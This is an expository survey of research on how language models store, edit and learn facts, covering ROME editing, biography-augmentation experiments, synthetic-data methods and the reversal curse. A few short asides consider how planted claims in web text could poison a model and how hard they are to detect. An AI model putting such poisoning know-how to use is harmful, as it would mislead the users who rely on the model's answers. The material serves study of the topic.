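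The restored vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers added, so a high score there doesn't show that layer 15 itself recalled the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored vectors in the lowest layers while keeping the feed-forward outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring the low-layer vectors no longer had an effect, so their effect must depend on feed-forward layers further up. The team concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject. Based on their 2023 experiments, Geva and colleagues attribute more of this recall to the early layers, but both teams place it at the subject's last token.

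### Rewriting a fact with one update

If a middle feed-forward layer stores the location of the Space Needle, editing that layer should change the model's output about where the Space Needle is. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes only $W$, the second of the two matrices in a feed-forward layer. They treated $W$ as a memory in which $Wk \approx v$ for many existing pairs of a key $k$ and a value $v$. The key is the whole list of match strengths that reaches $W$, not a single row as in the 2020 account.

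To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first needs a key $k_*$ for the subject. It runs the name through the model after 50 short random pieces of text and averages the results. It then searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" as the location. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else. Up to this point no weights have changed. The last step is the update:

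$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, so the subject now produces the new output. The matrix $C$, which the team estimated from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer usually receives. The update uses $C$ to change the outputs for those keys as little as possible. Any key $k$ for which $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k = 0$ gives the same output as before. The update is called "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

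The team tried this on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After an edit, the model almost always gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Two harder tests checked whether it also did this for reworded prompts, and whether its answers stayed the same for similar subjects that the edit shouldn't affect.

| Method | False answer preferred in reworded prompts | Right answer preferred for similar subjects |
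|---|---|---|
| No edit | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |

These scores only compare two candidate answers, so they don't show that the model would say "Paris" unprompted. Of the layers and tokens the team tested, ROME edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, the same place tracing had identified. The team took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

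### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) cast doubt on that inference. They found that editing layers other than those where tracing locates a fact can still change it, and that tracing results are a poor guide to the best layer to edit. ROME's default layer in GPT-J had come from tracing results averaged over many facts.

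Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so an edit can change the model's answer from a layer other than those that normally produce it. If layers 10 to 20 all add some support for "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 or layer 25 could add enough support for "Paris" to outweigh them without removing any of the support for "Seattle". Neither tracing nor editing alone shows where a fact is stored, because tracing tests which parts of the network the original answer depends on, while editing tests where a new contribution is enough to change the answer.

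It also follows that a successful edit may leave the old fact in place. Davidson and colleagues saw signs of this with ordinary fine-tuning. After teaching models an invented fact, they replaced the answer in every training sentence and trained further. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to judge proposed answers, they accepted both the new and the old. The training text had never stated that the old answer was wrong.

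### Edits that do not spread

Someone who learns that the Space Needle has moved to Paris will also conclude that it is in France. Researchers call such consequences the "ripple effects" of an edit, after a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues that tests for them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites that benchmark among the evidence that models can memorise a new fact and still fail to use it in further reasoning.

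A ROME edit changes a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

Editing one fact can also change what a model says about related facts, sometimes in ways the edit does not imply. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL described him as working with the physician Joseph Lister and as the inventor of the first vaccine. The model seems to have filled in details typical of famous doctors, which is closer to statistical generalisation than to logical inference.

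### Relations that a simple formula can read

The last step of recall picks one attribute from a vector that holds many. Mehri and Schütze cite 2024 work by Hernandez and colleagues as evidence that, for many relations, a linear formula comes close to doing this:

$$o \approx W_r\, s + b_r$$

Here $s$ is the vector for the subject and $o$ is a vector for the answer. The same matrix $W_r$ and offset $b_r$ have to work for every subject of a given relation, such as "is on the continent of". If they do, the network holds all the facts of that relation in a common form. Other relations do not fit such a formula well, even when the model can recall the answers.

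Mehri and Schütze tested whether this common form matters when a model learns something new. They took a relation the model already knew, such as the continent of each place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels of some places without explaining the rule. A model that has learned the label "crab" for Paris can label Munich correctly only if it uses what the two cities share.

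Across 70 relations and eleven models with 2 to 27 billion weights, success on the untrained subjects correlated strongly with how well a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning (0.87 to 0.92 in every model). The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text, and the number of answers and training subjects. A model can therefore recall a set of facts and still be unable to generalise from them. The study compared existing relations without making any of them more linear, so it doesn't prove that linearity causes the difference.

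Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with biographies support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning could extract a fact only if the network had encoded it linearly in its hidden states at the person's name.

### How a new fact reaches old circuits

Models sometimes draw the right conclusions from new facts. After fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo", a model may complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese", although the fine-tuning text never mentioned a language. Researchers use the term out-of-context reasoning for drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and are absent from the prompt. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) examines how the rest of the network can use a fact that fine-tuning has just stored.

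In their account, fine-tuning stores the link from John Doe to Tokyo as weight changes in certain "informative" components. Pretraining has already formed the other components. Upstream ones process the prompt and pass on a representation of John Doe, and downstream ones turn Tokyo into Japanese. The team calls this arrangement an extractive structure. To find the informative components, they estimated for each component how much more the original model would favour the right answer if they copied in only that component's fine-tuned weights.

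The location of these components depended on the role of the new fact. When the new fact was the first step, as with John Doe's city, they were mainly early and middle feed-forward layers at the name. In another test, the new fact was the second step. After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. Here the informative weights were mainly in late layers at the end of the prompt. This makes sense because the network first has to work out that the temple is in Tokyo, and by then the signal has passed the early layers, so a fact about Tokyo stored there would come too early to help.

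To check this, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight OLMo model while holding some of its 32 layers fixed. They measured the average rank of the right conclusion among the possible answers, where 0 is perfect.

| Layers held fixed | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

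With either group of layers fixed, the model still recalled the trained facts perfectly but was worse at drawing conclusions from them. This partly settles the dispute about location. A model can store a fact in many places and still answer a direct question about it, but the location determines which conclusions the model can reach. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest editing facts at every depth. However, out-of-context reasoning appeared only at certain learning rates (the size of each training update), and the team concentrated on those.

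They also proposed an explanation of how pretraining forms these structures. When a model is trained on a conclusion that follows from a fact it has already stored, it can lower its loss either by memorising the conclusion or by learning to derive it from that fact. If so, the order of the training data should matter. The team assigned animals to cities and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models trained on the "dax" facts first, or on the facts mixed with the "wug" conclusions, could later draw "wug" conclusions about new people. Models trained on all the conclusions first did much worse, even though they had learned the same sentences. They could still draw a few such conclusions, which the explanation doesn't account for.

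In a final test, the team took the weight changes from the stage when a model learned the conclusions and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the right conclusions for the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Weight changes from a model trained only on the conclusions improved it to just 8.38. The first set of changes seems to contain a reusable method for getting from a city to its animal.

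### Do fine-tuned facts go to the same layers?

Facts from fine-tuning seem to be stored in broadly the same regions as facts from pretraining, but the last layers seem to play a larger role. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. They then ran the original model and switched to the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens. Unlike blocking attention, this leaves the information already flowing through the network intact.

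Switching to the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. An answer counted as right if it was among the top five next tokens. Switching everywhere except those two positions recovered almost none of the accuracy, and in some cases switching at just one of them was enough. The fine-tuned weights could add the new fact at the name, as in the standard account, or at the last token, just before the answer, even when the name's vector contained nothing new.

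The second route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia. In the two newer models, it relied mostly on feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network and on the matrix that combines the output of the attention heads. Dai and colleagues suspect that models fail to reason with new facts partly because they store them this late, while multi-step reasoning often happens in the middle layers. None of these experiments taught a model the same fact once in pretraining and once in fine-tuning, so they compare the two stages only indirectly.

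Where a fact is stored also depends on the type of model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention. A developer who searched only the feed-forward layers of a Qwen model for a planted claim might therefore miss it.

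## Why can a model recite a fact yet fail to answer a question about it?

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting a fact from any of the text before it. If the fact only appears in one passage, the model can predict it from the preceding sentences and never connect it to the name a question would use. In small models trained from scratch, five versions of the passage with different wording and order are enough to prevent this. Large pretrained models seem to need far more variation, and some recent methods generate hundreds or thousands of tokens of varied text for every token in the original documents.

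### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of their 100,000 invented people six attributes: a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, always in that order, and the team picked the wording of each sentence at random from about 50 templates. The first sentence gave the person's name, and the others used a pronoun.

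In one experiment, a model with 124 million weights was trained from scratch on one biography per person, passing through the data 540 times. By the end, it could recite the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", it correctly answered only 9.7% of such questions about the other half.

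Even the 9.7% average overstates how well the model did, because more than half of it comes from birth dates. The model got 33% of those right and did poorly on the other attributes. The birth date was the only attribute that came directly after the name. A model with 682 million weights still failed after 1,350 passes, whichever fine-tuning settings the team tried, so the failure wasn't caused by too few exposures.

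What did help was augmentation, which means restating the same fact in varied wording, order or format before training on it.

| Biographies in pretraining, per person | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, standard order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, each shuffled | 70% |
| Five with different wording, each shuffled | 96.6% |

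Varying the sentence order helped more than varying the wording, and doing both worked best. Shuffling a single biography per person made results slightly worse, probably because the birth date no longer followed the name. Using the full name in every sentence instead of a pronoun also helped.

### Tying a fact to the wrong clue

To find out what the models had learned, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict all six attributes in a biography from the model's activations at each of six points, one just before each attribute. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at earlier points, close to guessing, and almost 100% of the time at the word directly before the employer. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes predicted all six attributes almost perfectly at the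 first point, after the name but before any of the attributes.

The first model had apparently learned rules such as "someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works for Meta". Enough such details identify one person among 100,000, so a rule like this can predict the training text perfectly, but it doesn't help answer a question that contains only a name.

Suppose the only training text about Ilse Marwick says that she was born in 1961, studied botany in Uppsala and founded the Tarn Institute. A model can learn to predict "Tarn Institute" from the year and the degree instead of her name, because the loss is equally low either way. If a second version of the text opens with the institute, only her name comes before it, so her name is the only clue that works in both versions.

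A further test supports this reading. The team generated biographies with three pairs of attributes in shuffled order, but always put the birth date before the birth city, the university before the subject, and the employer before the city of work. The probes predicted the second attribute of a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared, so the model was still using the shortcuts that the remaining order allowed.

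Another probe used only the person's name as input. Its accuracy closely matched the fine-tuned model's accuracy on questions across the different kinds of augmentation. Because the team controlled the training text, the experiments show that augmentation causes both improvements. They don't directly show that the first improvement causes the second, but that inference fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which attention can't extract a fact from the subject's vector unless the fact is there.

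Reading in both directions doesn't solve the problem. The team also trained a BERT-style model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. It could learn birth dates, whose parts are independent of each other, but it mostly failed on attributes such as "Bellevue, WA", where the easiest clue to a hidden word is the word next to it.

### Help from questions and from famous people

Allen-Zhu and Li found two ways to make facts extractable without rewriting every biography. One was to include questions in pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. A model pretrained on one biography of each person, mixed with questions about half the people, correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, the figure was 77.7%.

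This model first learned the answers for the people in its training questions, then linked those answers to the biographies, and only later learned to answer questions about everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a pupil who prepares for an exam from past papers. Questions made up 80% of the entries in the training mix, far more than in ordinary pretraining data. The result therefore shows that seeing questions early in training can help, but not that a realistic share of them would be enough.

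The other way was to add well-documented people. The team pretrained a model on the usual 100,000 people with one biography each, plus another 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only. Although the text about the less documented people was unchanged, the model's accuracy on questions about them was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. In the version with natural biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

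Varied text about some people seems to teach a model to attach facts to names in general, much as frequent repetition of a few names shortened the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. But the helpful text has to resemble the rest. When ordinary Wikipedia articles and books replaced the text about celebrities, the model's English improved but it still could not extract facts from the biographies. A planted page about an invented person would probably benefit from the same effect if it looked like the many real biographies on the web.

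### Do large pretrained models have the same problem?

Even a commercial model trained on varied biographies of many famous people can have trouble learning from a single new article. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model released in 2024, on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sports events that happened after its training data ended. After 40 passes through the articles, the model answered 11% of questions about them correctly.

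Fine-tuning the same model on sample conversations taught it a tone of voice very well. The team trained a separate model for each of ten tones, such as sarcastic or melancholic, and another AI system matched 96.3% of the models' replies to the right tone. Developers often conclude from such results that fine-tuning can teach style but not facts.

Zhao and colleagues argue that this comparison mixes up several differences. The tone task involves little information, has no numbers in it, and tests the model in the format it trained on. To separate these factors, they fine-tuned nearly 700 models and ran six kinds of test on each. They varied the number of facts (20, 200 or 4,000), the kind of fact, its subject and the format of the training text, while keeping the amount of text at roughly 10,000 characters per fact. They kept only the test questions that the model answered correctly five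 times out of five when the information was in its prompt.

The format of the training text made a large difference. For example, the fact that Nadeem Faraz, an invented author, has cited ten writers as influences could appear as a question with its answer, or in the middle of an encyclopedia-style article about him. Training on questions and answers gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except multi-step reasoning. It even beat training on articles when the test was to fill in a blank in an article, so a match between training and test formats can't fully explain the results.

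Zhao and colleagues suspect that models trained on long documents have trouble recalling a fact from the middle of one when asked directly. We would expect this from the biography probes, because an article surrounds each fact with clues, while a short question contains little except the name. But Zhao's team did not look inside Gemini, so this connection is still a guess. Allen-Zhu and Li also say that later work by Jiang and colleagues confirmed their results in a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion weights.

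Numbers were harder to learn than categories, such as which museum exhibited a fossil. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the number itself. Asked how many people had donated to an invented campaign, one answered 912 instead of 578. Zhao and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation. Numbers may be harder because they have more plausible alternatives than categories do, so a model must store more bits to get one exactly right.

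Accuracy also fell steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. The subject of the facts mattered much less. Facts about real things were about as easy to learn as facts about fictional things or a character the model was meant to play.

These experiments used LoRA and small datasets of at most tens of millions of characters. Zhao and colleagues expect different results from continued pretraining on much more text, the approach behind most current methods for teaching a model a collection of documents.

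### Why paraphrasing is not enough

The obvious way for a developer with only a few documents to get more text is to have a language model paraphrase them. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared paraphrasing with other ways of generating text, using about 4 billion words per method. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on the Wikipedia articles that 3,449 obscure questions were based on, and separately on the company filings that a set of finance questions were based on.

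| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, general prompt | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, told the type of test | 66.3% | 25.2% |

Five rewritten biographies gave 96.6% accuracy in the earlier experiment, while billions of words of paraphrase gave only 25.7% here, but the tasks are hard to compare directly. Each biography contained just six facts, and the fine-tuning questions had the same form as the test questions. A Wikipedia article contains many facts, and the test asked about obscure ones. A paraphrased article may also keep its facts in the original order, and the biography model reached only 41% when the biographies were reworded but not shuffled. Lin and colleagues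 add that a model soon runs out of new ways to paraphrase a document, which would explain why accuracy levelled off as they generated more paraphrases.

The Active Reading method has two steps. First, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, inventing an analogy or linking a new fact to a known one. Then it applies each proposal to the document separately, and the results become training text. For the Tarn Institute's annual reports, it might write a chronology of the directors, then a quiz about the budget. In one version, the prompt also describes the type of test, such as a trivia competition, so that the model can generate likely questions before it chooses how to study.

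Lin and colleagues found, as Zhao and colleagues did, that training on more documents made each fact harder to learn. When they added 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions dropped sharply. They recovered it by raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0003 and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text, without training for any more steps on the articles behind the questions. How much accuracy drops when a model is taught many facts at once therefore depends partly on the training settings.

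With those changes, they generated a trillion tokens from all 6 million Wikipedia articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article. The 8-billion-weight model trained on this text answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Since nearly every large model has trained on Wikipedia, this is strong evidence that models did not lack these facts because they were too small.

### Writing out the connections

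*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, which varies the content of the text more systematically. A language model first lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It then receives the document again with two or three of those entities and writes about how they are related in the document. Repeating this for all the pairs and many of the triplets produces a large amount of text in which each entity appears in many different contexts.

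The team applied this to 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo turned them into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many, which the team used for continued pretraining of Llama 3 8B. The model's closed-book accuracy on four-option questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of generated text. Paraphrases gave smaller gains, and the team stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

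The generated text shouldn't add any information to the documents. According to the team, it helps because it states conclusions that the documents leave implicit. If one page says that Ilse Marwick founded the Tarn Institute and another says that the institute is in Bergen, a text about Marwick and Bergen will probably say that she founded an institute there. A model trained on that sentence can answer "Where did Marwick found an institute?" by extraction alone, because the model that wrote the sentence already combined the two facts.

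They turned this idea into a simple mathematical model. It treats the documents as a network of entities and assumes that a language model knows only the relations that its training text states outright. After $t$ generated documents, the share of all pairs of entities whose relation the model knows is approximately:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the original documents relate directly, and $C$ is the additional share that a chain of stated relations connects. The formula groups these connected pairs by how often they come up. Group $k$ makes up a share $\mu(k)$ of them, and each new document has a probability $a_k$ of covering any given pair in that group. If $a_k$ is 1%, 100 documents cover about 63% of the group and 500 cover over 99%. New documents cover common pairs quickly and remote ones slowly, so the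 gains shrink as more documents are added. Accuracy can't exceed $p + C$, because rewriting the documents can't add a relation they don't imply.

The formula fits the measured accuracy closely, but this is only weak evidence for the explanation, because a sum of many terms with adjustable rates can fit most curves that rise and then flatten.

Higher question scores might only reflect better guessing among the options, so the team also asked the trained models to summarise the articles from memory. When they asked for more detail, the model trained on the original documents mostly added false claims. The EntiGraph model added many more true and important claims, with only a small increase in false ones.

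### Seven fixed prompts

Newer methods are not always better than simple ones. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the same seven prompts for every document. The prompts ask a language model to explain the key concepts, draw a mind map, work out implications, write demanding questions with answers, invent a case study, stage a discussion between two readers, and explain the text as a teacher would. Each prompt produces a seventh of the training text. The team compared this method with others at equal numbers of training tokens, on short Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), the documents EntiGraph used (QuALITY), and news articles with questions whose answers draw on several articles (MultiHop-RAG).

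| Training text | SQuAD, 120 million tokens | QuALITY, 455 million tokens | MultiHop-RAG, 15 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.3% | 39.3% | 60.9% |
| Paraphrases | 86.9% | – | – |
| Questions and answers | 89.6% | 52.3% | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% | 83.3% |
| SEAL | 74.2% | – | – |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% | 86.6% |

SPA came first each time, but some of its leads are tiny. On SQuAD, it beat Active Reading by one percentage point, or ten questions out of 974. The EntiGraph score on QuALITY also comes from the original paper, which used a different model to write the text. It is safer to conclude that a few well-chosen prompts work about as well as much more complicated procedures. On MultiHop-RAG, the model already scored 60.9% before training on the articles, so many of those questions can probably be answered without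 them.

Paraphrasing worked far better here than in Lin and colleagues' experiment. SQuAD passages are a paragraph long, and every answer is a phrase from the passage, so a paraphrase is likely to include the answer. The amount of text was also very large, about 4,000 times the length of the originals.

SEAL was the only method in the table that scored much lower on SQuAD. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text, rewarding text that helps another model answer questions better. It was the best method for small amounts of text, but as the amount grew, it kept producing similar text and its scores stopped improving. Tang and colleagues measured this similarity by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. SEAL's text shrank by a factor of 19, compared with about 4 for SPA and Active Reading.

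How much models learn depends on more than variety. They learned less from paraphrases than from questions and answers, even though the paraphrases were more varied by the same measure, shrinking by a factor of 5 instead of 9. When Tang and colleagues trained on text from one prompt at a time, using 22 million tokens, the prompt for implications did best, at 85.5%, and the prompt for key concepts did worst, at 79.0%. Text from all seven prompts together reached 87.7%.

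The generated text for QuALITY came from gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, so augmentation is cheap for attackers as well as developers.

### Alternatives to training on the text itself

A developer can also train a model to imitate a copy of itself that has the document in its prompt. In one task in *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the copy, called the teacher, gets a passage, a question and a prepared answer. The model being trained, called the student, gets only the question and the answer. At each token of the answer, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the student learns to answer as if it had read the passage.

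Talkie, the model in this task, has 13 billion weights and was pretrained only on English text from before 1931. Yuan and colleagues test it on 1,000 later facts, 100 per decade from the 1930s to the 2020s. Its pretraining can't have included facts such as the moon landing, so the test has some of the control that invented biographies provide, but with a realistically sized model. Seven leading AI systems competed to write the passages, questions and answers, each with up to 24 hours and 20 rounds of training. Kimi-3 had the best overall score across this task and two others, largely because of its results on this one.

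A more radical approach is to have one network produce weights for another. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov, 2026) tests a "hypernetwork" that reads a set of written facts and outputs a LoRA correction for a language model whose own weights stay frozen. The hypernetwork is trained to produce corrections that lead the language model to the right answer, using examples that each pair a question with one relevant fact and several random ones. The questions chain together up to four facts from Wikidata, a public database. As the language model grew, ordinary fine-tuning improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork on subjects like those in the training data, but the hypernetwork improved faster on philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which the training data had left out. The hypernetwork's advantage therefore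 seems to be in generalising to new subjects, not in recalling trained ones.

### Is it better to look the answer up?

Retrieval needs no training, so it is the natural comparison for all of this work. On the QuALITY questions, Llama 3 8B scored 60.4% with retrieval, compared with 56.2% closed-book after EntiGraph training. Using both gave 62.6%. The search step found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so the model was limited by how well it could use the text it was given. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt.

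That weakness also affects the claim that Active Reading works as well as having the documents in the prompt. On the Wikipedia questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.9% with the right documents in its prompt and, after Active Reading, 66.3% without them. But the 8B model had not been trained to follow instructions and was not very good at answering from documents. An instruction-trained Llama with 70 billion weights scored 90.6% with the same documents. On the finance questions, many of which require calculation or reasoning, even the 8B model did much better with the documents (44.4%) than after Active Reading (26.8%).

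The best result for training comes from SPA on SQuAD. Qwen2.5-7B scored 91.4% with the passages in its prompt and 91.3% without them after training. The model could read these passages well, so matching that score means it had learned almost everything needed to answer the questions. This took about 600,000 generated tokens for each paragraph-long passage.

Training seems to win even more clearly in the study of 2024 events by Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind EntiGraph), where supervised fine-tuning beat retrieval by about 16 percentage points. However, the fine-tuned model chose an option through a classifier trained for that purpose, while the model with retrieval had only three worked examples in its prompt to show it how to answer.

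The same study also tested the models on eight-option general science questions, many of which rely on knowledge from pretraining. On the physics questions, supervised fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.4% to 80.6%, while continued pretraining on a collection of science facts raised it only to 36.2%. Such a large gain on familiar material suggests that much of what the model learned was how to choose among the options. Some of its apparent knowledge of 2024 may have come from the same skill.

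## Why does learning "A is B" not teach "B is A"?

A model trained many times on "Ilse Marwick founded the Tarn Institute" can still fail to answer "Who founded the Tarn Institute?" Researchers call this the reversal curse. It largely disappears when the sentence is in the prompt, and developers can avoid it by training on text that states the fact in both orders. Several newer methods also raise scores on reversed questions, but the models that answer correctly seem to store the fact separately for each direction.

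### Testing both directions

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, used GPT-4 to invent people with unique descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Their training data put the name first for 30 of these people and the description first for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. Each fact had 30 wordings per order. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data and tested it with new wordings.

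| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50% is low partly because an answer had to match exactly, which is harder for a long description than for a name.

A model that scores zero may still have learned something, if the right name became more likely without becoming the most likely. To check, the team gave the models a description and compared the log probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of twelve runs, across four sizes of GPT-3. Changing the training settings, using a dataset of 40,000 documents and switching to Llama models didn't help either. But when the prompt contained the statement, even the smallest GPT-3, with 350 million weights, could reverse it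 almost every time.

The team also tested for the effect with real facts. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent's name instead, it named the celebrity for only 33% of those pairs, even with ten attempts at each. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

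This is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data, and the pairs included only facts that GPT-4 could already recall in one direction. GPT-4 may also have been trained to avoid questions about private individuals. Such training can't be the whole explanation, though, because Llama models without it were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

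### What the update changes

If we treat each phrase as one token, the loss on the Marwick sentence has three parts:

$$-\log P(\text{Ilse Marwick}) \;-\; \log P(\text{founded the} \mid \text{Ilse Marwick}) \;-\; \log P(\text{Tarn Institute} \mid \text{Ilse Marwick founded the})$$

The last part rewards the model for predicting the institute after Marwick's name. To answer the reversed question, the model needs a high value for

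$$P(\text{Ilse Marwick} \mid \text{Who founded the Tarn Institute?})$$

and nothing in the loss depends on this. The first part does make Marwick's name more likely, but only at the start of a text, where the institute hasn't appeared yet. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about the institute to the network's representation of Marwick. It would be sensible to add information about Marwick to the representation of the institute too, but the update depends only on the predictions in this sentence, not on questions that someone may ask later.

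A very simple network makes the asymmetry exact. Suppose that it stores one number, $W_{y,x}$, for how strongly an input $x$ supports an output $y$. Leaving aside constant factors, one training step on the Marwick sentence with learning rate $\eta$ makes these changes:

$$\Delta W_{y,\,\text{Marwick}} = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[y=\text{Tarn}] - p_y\big), \qquad \Delta W_{y,\,\text{Tarn}} = 0$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to $y$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else. For the input "Marwick", the update raises the score of the output "Tarn" and lowers the scores of all the others. The reversed question depends on $W_{\text{Marwick},\,\text{Tarn}}$, which the update doesn't change. If the text continues after "Tarn Institute", training also changes the numbers for the input "Tarn", but only to better predict what comes next.

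*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 proof along these lines by Zhu and colleagues. In a simplified one-layer transformer that starts with these weights at zero, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while that of the reverse answer never rises above chance. Large networks reuse the same weights for many facts, so an update for one direction could accidentally help the other, but the log probabilities from GPT-3 suggest that it doesn't measurably do so.

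The same asymmetry would limit the effect of a planted claim. Pages that all contain the sentence "The Tarn Institute is in Oslo" could change a model's answers about the institute, but would probably not make the model include it when asked to list institutes in Oslo.

### Finding a person from their details

Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch on their invented biographies, which always begin with the person's name. In a companion study to their work on extraction, they gave a model all six of a person's attributes and asked only for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero for people whose reversed questions were not in the training data. Using larger models, training on 50 times as many people, and mixing questions into pretraining made no real difference.

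Varying the biographies didn't help either, although five reworded and shuffled versions of each had been enough for the model to answer ordinary questions. In some versions every sentence began with the full name, so the name often followed a birth date. The model still didn't learn to recall the name from the date, probably because it could copy the name from the previous sentence. Accuracy improved only when the team rewrote the biographies so that some details came before the first mention of the name. Real articles also tend to introduce people by name and then repeat it, so they may teach the reverse direction less often than you would expect from counting how often a name follows a detail.

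The effect can also appear with existing text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, the 2023 version of GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. Given a Bible verse, it could find the previous one by writing down the verse number, subtracting one and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible text on the web often has numbers before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore suggest adding line numbers to important documents.

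### When the reverse does not follow

Some sentences of the form "A is B" can't be reversed. "Dogs are mammals" implies that mammals include dogs, not that all mammals are dogs. Jeon and colleagues use "A is B" as shorthand and count a reversed question as valid only if its answer follows from the original fact. Berglund and colleagues met this condition by making each description fit only one person.

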